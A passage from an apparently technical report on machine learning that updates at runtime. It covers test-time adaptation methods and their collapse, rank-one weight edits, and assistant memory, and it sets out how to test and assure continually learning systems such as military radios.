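MEMO averages the predictions over the copies and takes one training step to lower the entropy of that average. Averaging before calculating the entropy matters when the copies disagree. Suppose the network is 99% sure that one copy shows a cat and 99% sure that another shows a dog. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.06, so Tent's objective would already be near its minimum. The average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two categories. MEMO's step therefore pushes the network toward an answer that is confident and consistent across the copies.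 The software then classifies the original image and restores the old weights before the next image.

On CIFAR-10-C, Zhang and colleagues used MEMO to lower a small network's error rate from 22.5% to 19.6%. Averaging the predictions without changing any weights lowered it to 19.9%, so the weight change contributed only 0.3 percentage points. The weight change mattered more on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renderings of familiar objects. Averaging alone lowered the error rate there from 63.9% to 61.3%, while MEMO lowered it to 58.8%.

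MEMO improves a deep network's answer using one unlabelled input, but the improvement applies only to a single prediction on that same image. When Zhang and colleagues kept the new weights from image to image in preliminary experiments, the network tended to end up predicting the same label every time. MEMO's augmented copies of an image can reveal an inconsistent prediction, but they all come from one photograph, so they cannot show whether the new weights will suit the next one.

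In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Koziak and Guo (2026) compare the features the network extracts from the original image and its copies. Their software drops the version that agrees least with the others, weights the rest by agreement, and passes the pooled prediction to an existing adaptation method. They designed it for streams that contain hostile images, which can damage predictions for later images as well as for the hostile ones.

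### How long the updates take

Hwang and colleagues timed several methods on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with 50,000 images per corruption. The first five rows of the table show their total times divided by the number of images. Zhang and colleagues timed their methods on an older processor. All the times include the prediction itself.

| Method | Processor | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
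| No adaptation (Hwang and colleagues) | RTX PRO 6000 | 6 ms |
| Tent (Hwang and colleagues) | RTX PRO 6000 | 13–14 ms |
| EATA (Hwang and colleagues) | RTX PRO 6000 | 16–27 ms |
| OriTTA (Hwang and colleagues) | RTX PRO 6000 | 24–30 ms |
| SAR (Hwang and colleagues) | RTX PRO 6000 | 39–69 ms |
| Mixed statistics (Zhang and colleagues) | TITAN RTX | 25 ms |
| MEMO, 4 copies (Zhang and colleagues) | TITAN RTX | 104 ms |
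| MEMO, 64 copies (Zhang and colleagues) | TITAN RTX | 975 ms |

Tent's update adds seven or eight milliseconds to the prediction, and most of the other methods take tens of milliseconds in all. MEMO with 64 copies takes nearly a second, mainly because the software prepares the copies one after another. All the methods except MEMO are fast enough for a camera that delivers ten images a second. The times are less encouraging for a radio, since the faster processor in the table is a workstation graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory. An article on electronic warfare in Intersec (2022) claims times below a millisecond for support vector machines on ordinary processors and programmable chips, and says they can learn from a single example.

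### Collapse and the order of the examples

Averages over many corruptions can hide a total failure on one of them. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran each method 100 times on the fog images from ImageNet-C, in a different random order each time. They used a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which is supposed to be the more stable kind, and counted a run as collapsed if accuracy fell below 5%.

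Tent collapsed in all 100 runs. Several later methods collapsed in some runs and did well in others, depending on the order of the images. ReCAP, which favours images whose predictions stay consistent under small changes to their features, collapsed in 33 runs. A developer who tried it once would have had a 67% chance of seeing no collapse, and one who tried it three times would still have had about a 30% chance.

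In a second experiment, the network processed 750,000 images covering all 15 corruptions in sequence, without a scheduled reset to its original weights between corruptions. The images arrived either in random order or one category at a time. The table shows the average accuracy for both orders beside the fog results. DeYO selects images partly by checking whether scrambling the parts of an object changes the prediction. SAR skips uncertain images and looks for weights that tolerate small changes.

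| Method | Fog runs that collapsed | Full sequence, random order | Full sequence, one category at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 100% | 1.34% | 1.69% |
| EATA | 0% | 27.28% | 7.55% |
| SAR | 0% | 12.68% | 21.57% |
| DeYO | 66% | 12.52% | 12.35% |
| ReCAP | 33% | 13.94% | 10.92% |
| OriTTA | 0% | 40.81% | 41.98% |

The damage is largely cumulative, as successive updates spoil abilities that the original network had. Tent was 69.80% accurate on the brightness corruption when it started from the original weights, but only 1.48% accurate when the same images came after ten other corruptions. EATA's accuracy fell from 69.40% to 54.08% in the same comparison.

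EATA lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when the same images came one category at a time. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, its accuracy fell from 59.90% to 9.06%. When a category is absent for thousands of images, nothing stops the updates from degrading the network's ability to recognise it. SAR did better with the grouped order on ResNet-50, but its results varied so much between runs that the difference may be partly chance. On the transformer, the accuracy of most other methods differed by no more than about one percentage point between the two orders, so the effect of order depends heavily on both the network and the method.

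Niu and colleagues found that as a network collapses, its training steps first become very large and then shrink rapidly, which suggests that a few noisy images with large effects start the collapse. The network's features also become more alike and lean toward one category. Skipping the most uncertain images helps, but it doesn't remove images that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

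OriTTA, Hwang and colleagues' method, relies less on confidence. Before deployment, the software generates one synthetic image per category, adjusting the pixels to make the network's confidence in that category as high as possible. It uses these images and the frozen last layer to calculate a target point for each category in feature space. In use, it takes a training step on the current image only if the image's features already lie near the target for the predicted category, and the step moves the features closer to that target. It also keeps one recent image per predicted category, chosen from those with fairly confident predictions, and periodically trains on these stored images to move their features back toward their targets. If the network starts assigning more than a quarter of the stored images to one category, the software restores the original weights.

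On CIFAR-10-C, OriTTA scored 73.38% with a batch of one, compared with 56.49% for the unadapted network. This shows that a deep network can benefit from updates that each use a single image. The score is an average over streams of 10,000 images, so it doesn't show how much any one update contributes. Hwang and colleagues also chose the method's settings on the ResNet-50 benchmark in the table, though they used the same settings elsewhere. All the corruptions were artificial.

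These results show that "can't" is too strong, but Haigh's advice to retrain only the last layer mostly still holds. Test-time adaptation instead freezes the last layer and adjusts the features that feed it. It can therefore compensate for fog or a drifting sensor, but it cannot add a new kind of radar to a classifier that has no output for one. That requires retraining the last layer, which cannot repair features that the conditions have distorted. A system that faces both problems would need both kinds of update, and each would change the data the other depends on.

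### Setting the output for one input

A layer can learn a new association from one example in a single calculation. Apart from normalisation and similar operations, a layer is a table of weights W that multiplies a list of input numbers k to give an output Wk. If the output should have been v, the following change corrects it:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk)

Here kᵀ is the list k written as a row, kᵀk is the sum of the squares of its numbers, and v − Wk is the error. Multiplying the error, a column, by the row kᵀ gives a table the same size as W. The table is rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row, here kᵀ. For the input k, the new output is Wk + (v − Wk), which is exactly v. The gain is 1, and multiplying the added term by a number less than 1 would lower it. Of all the changes to W that produce v, this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

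The change to W also affects other inputs. For another input q, the output moves by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀq)/(kᵀk)

If k and q both have length 1, the fraction is their overlap, kᵀq. Suppose the overlap is 0.3 and the update raises one of the outputs for k by 10, from 2 to 12. The same output for q rises by 3, although nobody has supplied an example of q. If that output was correct at 5, it is now wrong at 8. Outputs do not change for inputs that have zero overlap with k, and they move the other way for inputs with negative overlap.

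The training step for a classifier's last layer has the same form, where the error is the difference between target and probability and the input is the features φ. Its spillover therefore follows the same rule.

An overlap of 0.3 is realistic. Hwang and colleagues measured the angles between the features of their synthetic images for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. If the categories were evenly spread, every overlap between unit-length features would be close to zero, but for ResNet-50 the overlaps differed from that value by 0.31. One reason is that many networks replace negative feature values with zero, so no overlap can be negative. When the features were measured from a point nearer their centre, the deviation fell to 0.07. An update that used these re-centred features would usually spill over less.

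The software can also protect a particular input. To leave q unchanged, it removes from k the part that lies along q, which gives p = k − 0.3q for unit lengths and an overlap of 0.3. It then uses

W′ = W + (v − Wk)pᵀ/(pᵀk)

Because pᵀq is zero, q keeps its old output, and k still gets v. The change to the weights is about 5% larger than before. At an overlap of 0.9, it would be about 2.3 times as large, with correspondingly more risk to unprotected inputs. Once the software protects as many independent inputs as the layer has input numbers, it can't change the weights without changing the output for at least one of them.

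The rule also explains why learning the same examples in a different order can produce a different model. Suppose two inputs of length 1 have an overlap of 0.3, and a layer outputs 0 for both but should output 10 for the first and 0 for the second. Learning the first example changes the outputs to 10 and 3, and then learning the second changes them to 9.1 and 0. In the opposite order, the second example changes nothing because its output is already 0, and the first then changes the outputs to 10 and 3. Repeating both examples several times would bring the outputs close to 10 and 0, but the system can do that only if it has kept the examples.

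### Model editing and layers that update as they read

Model editing applies updates like this to a trained language model to change one fact, such as who holds an office. An editor picks a layer where the representation of the subject, k, seems to retrieve information about it, then looks for an output v that makes the model give the new answer. Changing the weights is quick, since a modern graphics processor can rewrite the roughly 17 million weights in a 4,096-by-4,096 table in well under a millisecond. Finding v is slower because it usually takes repeated forward and backward passes through much of the model.

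The spillover is part of what makes an edit useful. A reworded question produces a slightly different k, and the edit affects it only because the new k overlaps with the original. But a question about the previous holder of the office may overlap just as much. The edit would then affect both questions equally, so an editor who wants to change only the first has to protect the second explicitly. Software can do this approximately for many inputs by collecting statistics on the layer's usual inputs and steering the change away from common directions.

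Successive edits also disturb one another. In a layer with d input numbers, two randomly chosen inputs of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√d, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. After n edits with unrelated corrections of similar size, the disturbance to any other input is about √(n/d) times one correction. For the same layer, that is about 16% of a correction after 100 edits and a full correction after 4,096. Real inputs resemble one another more than random ones do, so damage should appear sooner. This calculation covers only the edited layer, and later layers may weaken or amplify the error. Anyone editing the model therefore has to test all of it on unrelated questions after each edit.

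In some networks, the weights change during ordinary use. Communications of the ACM describes work at Uber in which each connection has a fixed weight from training and a variable part called a Hebbian trace:

effective weight = fixed weight + plasticity coefficient × trace

In the simplest version, the trace is a running average of the activity at one end of the connection multiplied by the activity at the other. Training sets the coefficient, which determines how much each connection can change in use. Thomas Miconi, the project's lead researcher, said the aim was to learn quickly, often from a single exposure. The networks adapted to new situations in image recognition and maze exploration without retraining. Ziv Bar-Joseph of Carnegie Mellon University, who was not involved, thought it was too early to say whether the method would matter for large applications.

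For a whole layer, each new contribution to the trace is a column of outputs times a row of inputs, so it is also a rank-one change. Unlike the correction rule, it does not subtract what the layer already outputs. If the same pair arrives twice, a plain sum of products stores it twice, whereas under the correction rule the error is zero the second time and nothing changes. A running average keeps the trace from growing without limit by letting old contributions fade.

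Some recent language models contain layers that apply a version of the correction rule to each piece of text as they process it. The rule updates a table of numbers that serves as working memory for the current text. The software normally clears this table afterwards, and the trained weights do not change. These models learn from single inputs online, within limits that their designers set in training. Because the table has a fixed size, newer entries in a long text interfere with older ones, just as successive edits interfere with each other.

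### Training a language model on the text in front of it

In test-time training, a model goes through ordinary training steps on an input before answering. Niu and colleagues describe the original version for images, in which developers train a network both to recognise objects and to work out how far a picture has been rotated. In use, the software rotates the new image by a known amount, so it can use the rotation task to train the layers that both tasks share.

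Language models don't need a second task, because any text contains its own training signal. The model can predict each word from the words before it, then adjust its weights to make the word that actually appears more likely. This can teach it the vocabulary and style of an unfamiliar document. If the input contains a few solved examples of a puzzle, the software can instead train on altered versions of them and then attempt the unsolved puzzle. None of this training checks whether the text is true, so training on a document with an error makes the model more likely to repeat the error.

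Updating a large model on one document takes longer than a few milliseconds. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one), compared with two for reading. For a model with 8 billion weights and a document of 1,000 tokens, one training step takes about 48 trillion operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need 0.12 seconds for one step and more than a second for ten. These estimates exclude the time needed to move data.

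The software can discard the new weights after the answer, which limits any harm to one task. If it keeps them, the problems of spillover, forgetting and order described above apply. Developers also have to check more than factual accuracy, since researchers have found that training on a single example can weaken refusals a model learned in earlier training.

To make changes easier to undo, developers often put them in an adapter, a small set of extra weights beside the original ones. The layer then uses W + BA instead of its original weights W, where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the layer. A rank-1 adapter has the same form as the edit in the previous section. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

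Training an adapter normally takes many steps, but a second network can learn to generate an adapter directly. Developers first train this generator on many documents, rewarding it for adapters that let the main model answer questions about a document without seeing the document. The generator can then read a new document once and output the numbers for A and B without further training. This takes about as long as it takes a network of the generator's size to read the document.

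With a generated adapter, the slow part of learning happens before deployment, much as it does with frozen features. The update rule F stays fixed, but it is a neural network with millions of weights instead of a formula. A short calculation gives the spillover of a rank-one edit, but the effect of a generated adapter depends on everything the generator learned. Given a document unlike those it was trained on, the generator may produce an adapter with errors that no one can predict from the formula W + BA.

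### Assistants that remember without changing their weights

An assistant can remember a user across conversations without any of these methods. During or after a conversation, software picks out information worth keeping and saves it to a database as a short piece of text. In a later conversation, it adds some of the stored records to the model's input. This is also a runtime update, although the model's weights stay the same.

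It is also a direct case of learning from one example. If a user mentions once that she is a vegetarian, the assistant can take that into account in every later recipe it suggests. Writing the record can take a few milliseconds. Using a language model to select what to write takes longer, often seconds, but this can happen after the user has received an answer.

The accuracy of a stored memory depends heavily on how the software summarises the conversation. Suppose a user says that his daughter, who is visiting for a week, is allergic to peanuts. A record that reads "user is allergic to peanuts" names the wrong person and omits that the information will soon stop being relevant. The model will treat the mistake as background knowledge in later, unrelated conversations. A text record is much easier to find and delete than a change spread over millions of weights, but the mistake may remain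 if the software has already copied it into other summaries.

Retrieval reintroduces a form of spillover. Many systems choose records by comparing numerical representations of the new question and the stored texts, so they can retrieve a record whenever its wording or subject is similar. A note about one client's preferences may then influence an answer about another client. Order also matters when two records conflict, because the answer can depend on which one the software retrieves and whether it marks the newer one.

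An assistant can use stored text to remember a fact from last week, so its memory is not evidence that its weights have changed. Similarly, a company that says it trains on user conversations may be collecting them for a later version of the model rather than updating the deployed one. As of October 7, 2026, it is unclear whether any developer of a frontier language model says that its deployed model updates its weights from individual users' examples.

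## Testing a system that will change after the test

Suppose a tester tries a radio's signal classifier on 3,000 signals and sees no dangerous errors. If the true rate of dangerous errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 trials, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. If the rate were above 1 in 1,000, at least 95% of such tests would therefore find a dangerous error, and statisticians call 1 in 1,000 the 95% upper bound. For n trials without a dangerous error, the bound is about 3/n.

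The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the model stays the same. A runtime update breaks the last assumption. The bound still holds for the tested model, but the radio no longer uses that model.

Part of the evidence carries over. The new model can fail only where the old one failed or where the two give different answers, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of inputs on which the models differ

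Software can estimate the share of answers that an update changes by running the old and new models on the same stored signals, which don't need labels. If the old model's failure rate was 0.1% and the two models differ on 2% of signals, the new failure rate could be as high as 2.1%, or it could be lower than before if the new answers are corrections. After ten updates that each change 2% of the answers, the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate has risen to about 20%.

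The radio could instead repeat the test after each update. With 3,000 labelled signals in memory and a millisecond per signal, a retest takes three seconds, during which the radio must either wait or use an untested model. Because the stored signals date from before the surprise, a retest can detect damage to old abilities but can't check whether the radio has learned the new signal correctly. Repeating the test also raises the chance that at least one result is wrong. If each of 100 retests gives a bound with 95% confidence, about five of the bounds could be wrong. A tester who wants 95% confidence that all 100 are correct needs about 7,600 trials per retest.

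### Testing sequences of experiences

Testing every possible future model in advance is rarely practical. If a radio meets ten conditions once each, it can meet them in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 different orders. At one second per order, testing them all would take six weeks, and with twelve conditions it would take about 15 years.

The number of states a system can reach after deployment depends on its update rule. Under many rules, the order in which examples arrive affects the result, but a nearest-neighbour classifier that only adds records ends up with the same memory whatever the order. With one record per condition, ten conditions can produce only 1,024 different memories, one for each possible subset.

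Testers can sample sequences of experiences at random instead of testing every possible order. In each trial, the tester restores the starting model, draws a random sequence and lets the system update as it works through the sequence. The trial counts as a failure if the system makes a dangerous error at any point. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 sequences lead to a dangerous error. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible sequences.

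Testers need to restore the starting model before each trial. A run with 3,000 updates counts as only one trial, because an early error can affect every later model.

The bound applies only to sequences drawn the same way the tester drew them. About 3,600 of the 3,628,800 orders could lead to failure and the bound would still hold. If only one order leads to failure, 3,000 random draws have about a 1 in 1,200 chance of including it.

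The bound is still useful when conditions in use differ somewhat from the test. If no sequence is more than ten times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the bound, or 1%. However, an opponent who finds an order that causes failure can send it every time. That order is then 3,628,800 times as likely as in the test, so the bound no longer limits the failure rate.

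In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, EATA did not collapse in any of 100 fog runs, which puts the 95% upper bound on its collapse rate at about 3%. That bound holds only for images in random order, and EATA did far worse when images were grouped by category. A camera that films one scene for an hour produces images in an order closer to the grouped one.

Testers can also search for bad sequences deliberately. *T&E of Cognitive EW* (Tate, 2020) describes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which tests autonomous systems in simulation. The tool builds a statistical model of the system's performance, finds test settings where performance changes steeply and concentrates further tests there. A similar search over sequences could find failures that random draws would miss. But a search that finds no failures gives no bound on the failure rate,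 because its trials are not random draws from the conditions of use.

### Validating the learning process

Haigh wants testers to validate the learning process rather than the learned model. Her slides add one step to the usual workflow, updating the model with each new observation in operation, so testers have to evaluate that step too. Her list of talks, *Presentations*, shows that she has lectured on assuring in-mission learning since at least February 2023.

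Her twelve learning goals include generalisation to surprise and the system's ability to judge its own confidence, and another slide adds stability. The slides don't define measures for these properties. The table gives a possible measure for five of them, each with a way a poor system could still score well.

| Property | Possible measurement | How a poor system could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Number of examples needed to reach a set accuracy on a new condition | By using a gain of 1 in a test without noise |
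| Stability | Loss of accuracy on old conditions after learning a new one | By using a gain of 0, so that it never learns |
| Data needed | Accuracy after runtime learning when the starting model had less training data | By keeping near-copies of the test conditions in the remaining data |
| Generalisation to surprise | Accuracy on conditions that developers did not have | By facing only hidden conditions that resemble known ones |
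| Self-assessed confidence | Whether 90% of answers given with 90% confidence are right | By reporting its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer |

Tests need to measure learning rate and stability in the same run, with the same settings, because a developer can improve either at the expense of the other. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) make a related recommendation in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses. They want tests to measure the time, money and data a system needs to learn a new behaviour, and to confirm that its original skills have not regressed.

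They warn that developers can make a system look like a fast learner by using more data and computing power than it would have in the field. They propose giving developers a fixed amount of data, a budget and a deadline, then measuring what the system can do at the end. They had retraining by developers in mind, and expected the result to reflect industry's agility more than the system's. For a runtime update, the corresponding limits would be on the number of examples and the time in milliseconds.

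The results of confidence tests depend heavily on the mix of cases. Porter and colleagues give the example of a machine that checks routes for mines. In a test with 100 mined and 100 clear routes, it correctly identifies 99 of the mined routes and 95 of the clear ones, for an accuracy of 97%. But only 69% of its warnings are correct if one route in ten has mines, and only 17% if one in a hundred does.

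The same arithmetic applies to a radio that updates its model whenever it classifies a signal as unknown. With those error rates and one unknown signal in a hundred, five out of six updates would come from known signals. A test with equal numbers of known and unknown signals would not show this.

### Closed-loop simulation

A radio that learns from the results of its actions influences which examples it gets next. A replayed recording can't reproduce this influence, because it contains only the results of an earlier system's actions.

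Suppose a radio always uses the setting with the highest predicted delivery rate. Setting A delivers 70 packets out of 100, setting B normally delivers 90, and the radio predicts both rates correctly. A burst of interference then cuts B to 20 packets. With a gain of 0.5, the prediction for B drops to 55, so the radio switches to A. If it never tries B again, the prediction stays at 55 and the radio keeps using A even after B recovers. Now suppose a tester replays a log from a radio that kept using B. The next observation of 90 raises the prediction to 72.5, so the learner appears to recover from an error that would have been permanent in the field.

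In a closed-loop simulation, the software under test chooses an action and the simulator calculates its effect. The software updates its model from the result, and its next action changes what the simulator presents. An abstract for a lecture by Haigh calls for automated closed-loop testing at multiple resolutions, which presumably means many quick, coarse simulations and fewer detailed ones.

She also calls for ways to test how effective actions are. A simulator helps because the tester knows the true cause of every effect. For instance, if a simulated enemy radar shuts down on schedule just after the system starts jamming it, the tester can check whether the system wrongly learns that the jamming worked.

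Haigh (2025), in *Assuring Cognitive Systems*, argues that closed-loop testing is essential for simulating novel experiences. But a simulator can only include experiences that a programmer has thought of. It may also use the same physical formulas as the learner, in which case the learner does well partly because the simulated world contains nothing that those formulas leave out. Having a separate team build the simulator reduces this risk, though both teams may still overlook the same effect.

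### Removing data and holding out conditions

*Hands-on Cognitive EW (Agenda)*, a training course outline by Haigh, proposes ablation tests to find out how much prior data a system needs. A tester trains one starting model on all the available data and others on half of it, a quarter of it and none, then puts each model through the same sequences of new experiences.

Suppose accuracy on new signals after ten examples is 90% with all the prior data and 88% with a quarter of it. The system needs little prior data and may be suitable for a region where little exists. If accuracy instead falls to 40%, the system depends on data that someone must collect before each deployment. The tester should also run the full starting model with updates switched off. If accuracy is still 89%, runtime learning adds almost nothing and may not be worth the risk.

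Testers can check how well a system handles unfamiliar conditions by holding some out of its initial training. Suppose they know of 12 conditions and hold out two. There are 12 × 11/2 = 66 possible pairs. For each pair, the developers train a starting model on the other ten conditions, and the testers present the held-out two during operation. Holding out two conditions rather than one shows whether learning the second spoils what the system learned about the first. Presenting each pair in both orders takes 132 runs. If each starting model takes five hours to train, training all 66 takes about two weeks on one machine.

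The 3/n bound does not apply to the 66 results because they are not independent trials. Any two of the starting models share at least eight of their ten training conditions. The average can also mislead if two of the 12 radars are nearly identical, because hiding only one of them leaves a close copy in the training data. Only one of the 66 splits hides both, and its result is a better guide than the average to how the system will handle radars unlike any in the training data.

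Porter and colleagues add that developers may prepare for a hidden condition if they can guess it. They suggest having a separate team invent new tactics, or even using a nonsense situation, since the test is only meant to measure how well the system learns.

Each condition is a combination of factors, such as terrain, weather and transmitter type. Ten factors with four values each give more than a million combinations, which Haigh's outline calls the combinatorial explosion of test axes. Lanus and Freeman's *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* describes a way to reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of values from different factors instead of every full combination. Those ten factors have 720 such pairs, and a single test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. The method can miss a failure that requires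 three particular values at once.

Lanus and Freeman also describe a version of the hold-out test that removes one combination from the training data, trains a new model from scratch with everything else the same, and compares results on test images with and without that combination. For a model that finds aircraft in satellite images, average resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both the share of detections that were correct and the share of aircraft it found. Season affected only the share of aircraft found, and maximum viewing angle affected neither. Testers could use these results to decide which conditions to hold out.

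In another experiment, a model trained on images of Southern California got worse when applied to Northern California, but a model trained on the north did not get worse in the south. The northern images covered more of the south's pairs of values than the southern images covered of the north's. In a related experiment, retraining with a small number of images chosen to fill gaps in coverage raised accuracy more than adding the same number at random. This suggests that the value of a new example depends on what the earlier data lack. However, all these models learned before deployment, so the experiments don't show how well a model would learn from such an example at runtime.

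It is unclear whether anyone has published results from process tests of a radio or radar that learns in operation. Haigh's slides, abstracts and course outline list methods but give no results. Her course covers a fielded system and results showing improvement from learning during the mission, but the outline lists its lectures as classified at secret or above.

The closest public evidence comes from other fields. Allard and colleagues tested the FLAIR robot in closed-loop trials of a learning process on real hardware. But they did only 20 runs per setting, so even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 14%.

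### Assurance cases

Test results don't by themselves show that a system is safe to use. Tate, who works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, proposes organising them into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is dependable enough for a stated use. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026-2 requires an assurance case to have a top-level claim, supporting claims, evidence and explicit assumptions.

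He recommends planning an assurance case backwards, starting with the argument that would convince the people who certify the system. Testers then decide what evidence that argument needs, which measurements would supply the evidence and what equipment can take those measurements. They also write test oracles, rules for deciding whether behaviour, including behaviour inside the software, is acceptable.

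Porter and colleagues recommend that systems record their own inputs, outputs and intermediate steps, because human descriptions of a situation are too coarse to reproduce what the system did. If a system learns in operation, the record must also include the starting model and every example it has learned from since, in order. Without these, investigators can't reconstruct the model that failed.

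Tate explains why the usual kinds of evidence are harder to obtain for autonomous systems. There are too many possible situations to test them all. Testers don't know all the factors that matter, and they can't assume that performance changes smoothly between the points they test. Runtime monitors, which check a system in operation, interact with its other functions and need tests of their own.

Tate says learning after deployment requires periodic tests for lost abilities and models that predict how learning might change the system's behaviour. Traditional operational testing evaluates a system as it is today, whereas testers would now have to evaluate "the system it might become". His presentation doesn't offer a method for doing this, but sequence trials offer a partial solution. A tester can start 3,000 simulated futures from the current model, run each for 100 updates and report the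 worst outcomes as well as the average.

An assurance case for a learning radio should also state how long each piece of evidence remains valid. The starting model's test score is valid only until the first update. Proof that the update rule changes only the last layer is valid until someone replaces the rule. Trials of 100 updates are valid evidence for up to 100 updates, and only while the signals in use resemble those in the trials. Beyond either limit, the radio would need a reset or new trials.

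*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a written contract for each learned component. The contract states the conditions under which developers expect the component to work and the properties its outputs should have. Engineers would revise it as the model, its training data and the evidence from use change.

Engineers can revise a contract if a new model appears every month, but not for a radio that updates every second. The radio's contract would have to describe properties shared by every model the update rule can produce. Zheng and colleagues also want a component to report an unknown or degraded state when its assumptions fail, which would at least alert the rest of the system that the evidence no longer applies.

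In 2020, Porter and colleagues concluded that the US Department of Defense should not "at this time" pursue systems that learn continuously in operation. They argued that such systems would need constant testing, since any change might make them worse. They preferred to record new experiences, retrain periodically and test the result before distributing it. They proposed that, if the department built continuously learning systems anyway, military units should run simple checks regularly and an expert should run more detailed ones less often. Formally tested upgrades would occasionally make all the systems consistent again.

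They argued in part that machine learning needs too much data, citing game-playing software from OpenAI that needed 10,000 years of simulated play to reach a level that typically takes a person 10,000 hours. That comparison is weak evidence against small updates to a model that already contains physical knowledge, and FLAIR has since adapted to damage after seconds of driving. Their objection about testing still holds. Periodic retraining is safer for systems that can wait for it, but Haigh's argument concerns radios that can't wait.

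### Perfect scores and failures outside the tests

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a changing system can pass every test at every stage and still always fail on cases just outside them. The single-author preprint is about hypothetical AI systems that rewrite their own programs, but the argument applies to any series of models.

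A model that changes between tests can score 100% at every stage even though almost all its possible answers are wrong. In one construction, the possible inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At stage t, the tester checks inputs 0 to t, and the model answers these correctly but every later input wrongly. At stage 3, it passes four tests but fails on input 4. At stage 4, the tester adds input 4, and the updated model answers it correctly but fails on input 5. Gumbau Mezquita extends the construction to any verifier that checks a finite set of inputs at each stage and approves every system that answers them all correctly.

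The proof shows that such a series of models is possible, not that it is likely. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that whether a particular system ever fails this way is an empirical question. The proof also depends on several assumptions:

- The number of possible inputs is unlimited. A radio that reads 1,000 samples of 16 bits has a finite number, 2 to the power of 16,000, but that is far too many to test, so dropping this assumption makes little practical difference.
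- The verifier judges a model only by its answers, without examining its weights or update rule.
- The tests are fixed in advance, so the construction can use the list of tests to decide where each model fails.
- A single wrong answer on any input makes the system unsafe.

The argument is much weaker if the tests are not known in advance. If a tester draws 3,000 new inputs at random after each update, from the signals the radio receives in use, the model can't have been built around them. A perfect score then again bounds the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000. Gumbau Mezquita maintains that statistical retesting doesn't escape the problem. He is right that it can't guarantee there are no failures, since some may remain among rare inputs, but his proof doesn't rule out a bound on how often failures occur.

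Gumbau Mezquita also proves in the preprint that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will stay the same after the next change. This does not rule out a proof for one particular system. The result builds on Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property.

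He then concludes that the question remains undecidable even for someone who knows that the current program is safe. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification deletes every answer except the one for input 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe can predict the outcome. The conclusion does hold for some other modifications, such as one that makes a program unsafe only if it would ever output a zero, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would.

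Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply to a system that can make only a small, fixed set of changes to itself. A classifier that retrains only its last layer can be restricted enough that a tester can prove something about all its future models. Suppose each signal's feature vector has a length of at most 1, and the software keeps each category's weight vector within a distance of 0.1 of its tested value. No series of updates can then move a category's score for any signal by more than 0.1. If the correct category leads the next one by more than 0.2 in the test, it will still lead after every permitted update, even if an opponent chose the examples.

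A tester who finds such a lead for 2,950 of 3,000 test signals knows that those 2,950 answers will never change. The guarantee covers only the categories that existed during the test, so a category added later needs a limit on its own scores. The radio also can't learn anything that requires a larger change to the weights than the guarantee allows, which may include the new signal it most needs to learn.

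## Checks and limits while the system is learning

Developers who let the weights change more than such a guarantee allows can add protection during operation. An update check tests a new model before the system uses it, and an action limit blocks dangerous commands whatever the system has learned. A bad model can pass the update check, and without an action limit the robot may then act on it. An action limit doesn't correct what the robot has learned, so a robot with no update check may keep a bad model indefinitely.

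### Replaying stored cases

The simplest update check runs the new model on a fixed set of test cases and rejects the update if the results get worse. If the system has only 100 milliseconds for the check and each case takes one millisecond, it can run 100 cases. Even a perfect score then gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Developers may therefore prefer to fill the set with the cases where an error would do the most harm, although the 3% bound then no longer applies to ordinary use.

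A replay check also relies on the right answers staying the same, which is reasonable for the identity of a known radar but not for how a robot responds to its motors. If a robot's left track loses half its speed, a correct new model will fail tests recorded before the damage, and the check will keep a model that describes the undamaged robot. A system that learns about its own body needs to be checked against recent measurements.

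### Running two models side by side

The system can also run the new model alongside the old one for a while, with only the old one controlling its behaviour. Only the inputs on which the models disagree help show which is better. Suppose a classifier handles 100 inputs a second, the models disagree on 2% of them, and one of the two is right each time. If the models were equally good, the new one would have a 1 in 32 chance of being right in five disagreements in a row. Such a run is therefore fairly good evidence for the new model, but it takes at least 2.5 seconds to collect.

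The software also needs a way to check which model was right. A robot can compare both predictions with its measured motion, but a radio may never receive confirmation of who sent a signal. A side-by-side run also doesn't show how the new model would perform if it were in control, because its choices would have led to different inputs.

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these checks in a design for the US Navy, which wants to track aircraft on ship decks automatically. Each neural network has a reserved set of weights and an active set that changes with new data. The software replaces the reserved weights only if the active ones meet the safety and performance standards and the reserved ones don't. One optional setting also allows replacement when the active weights perform better, and another requires a person to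 approve each replacement. The design also uses a fixed test set to detect forgetting.

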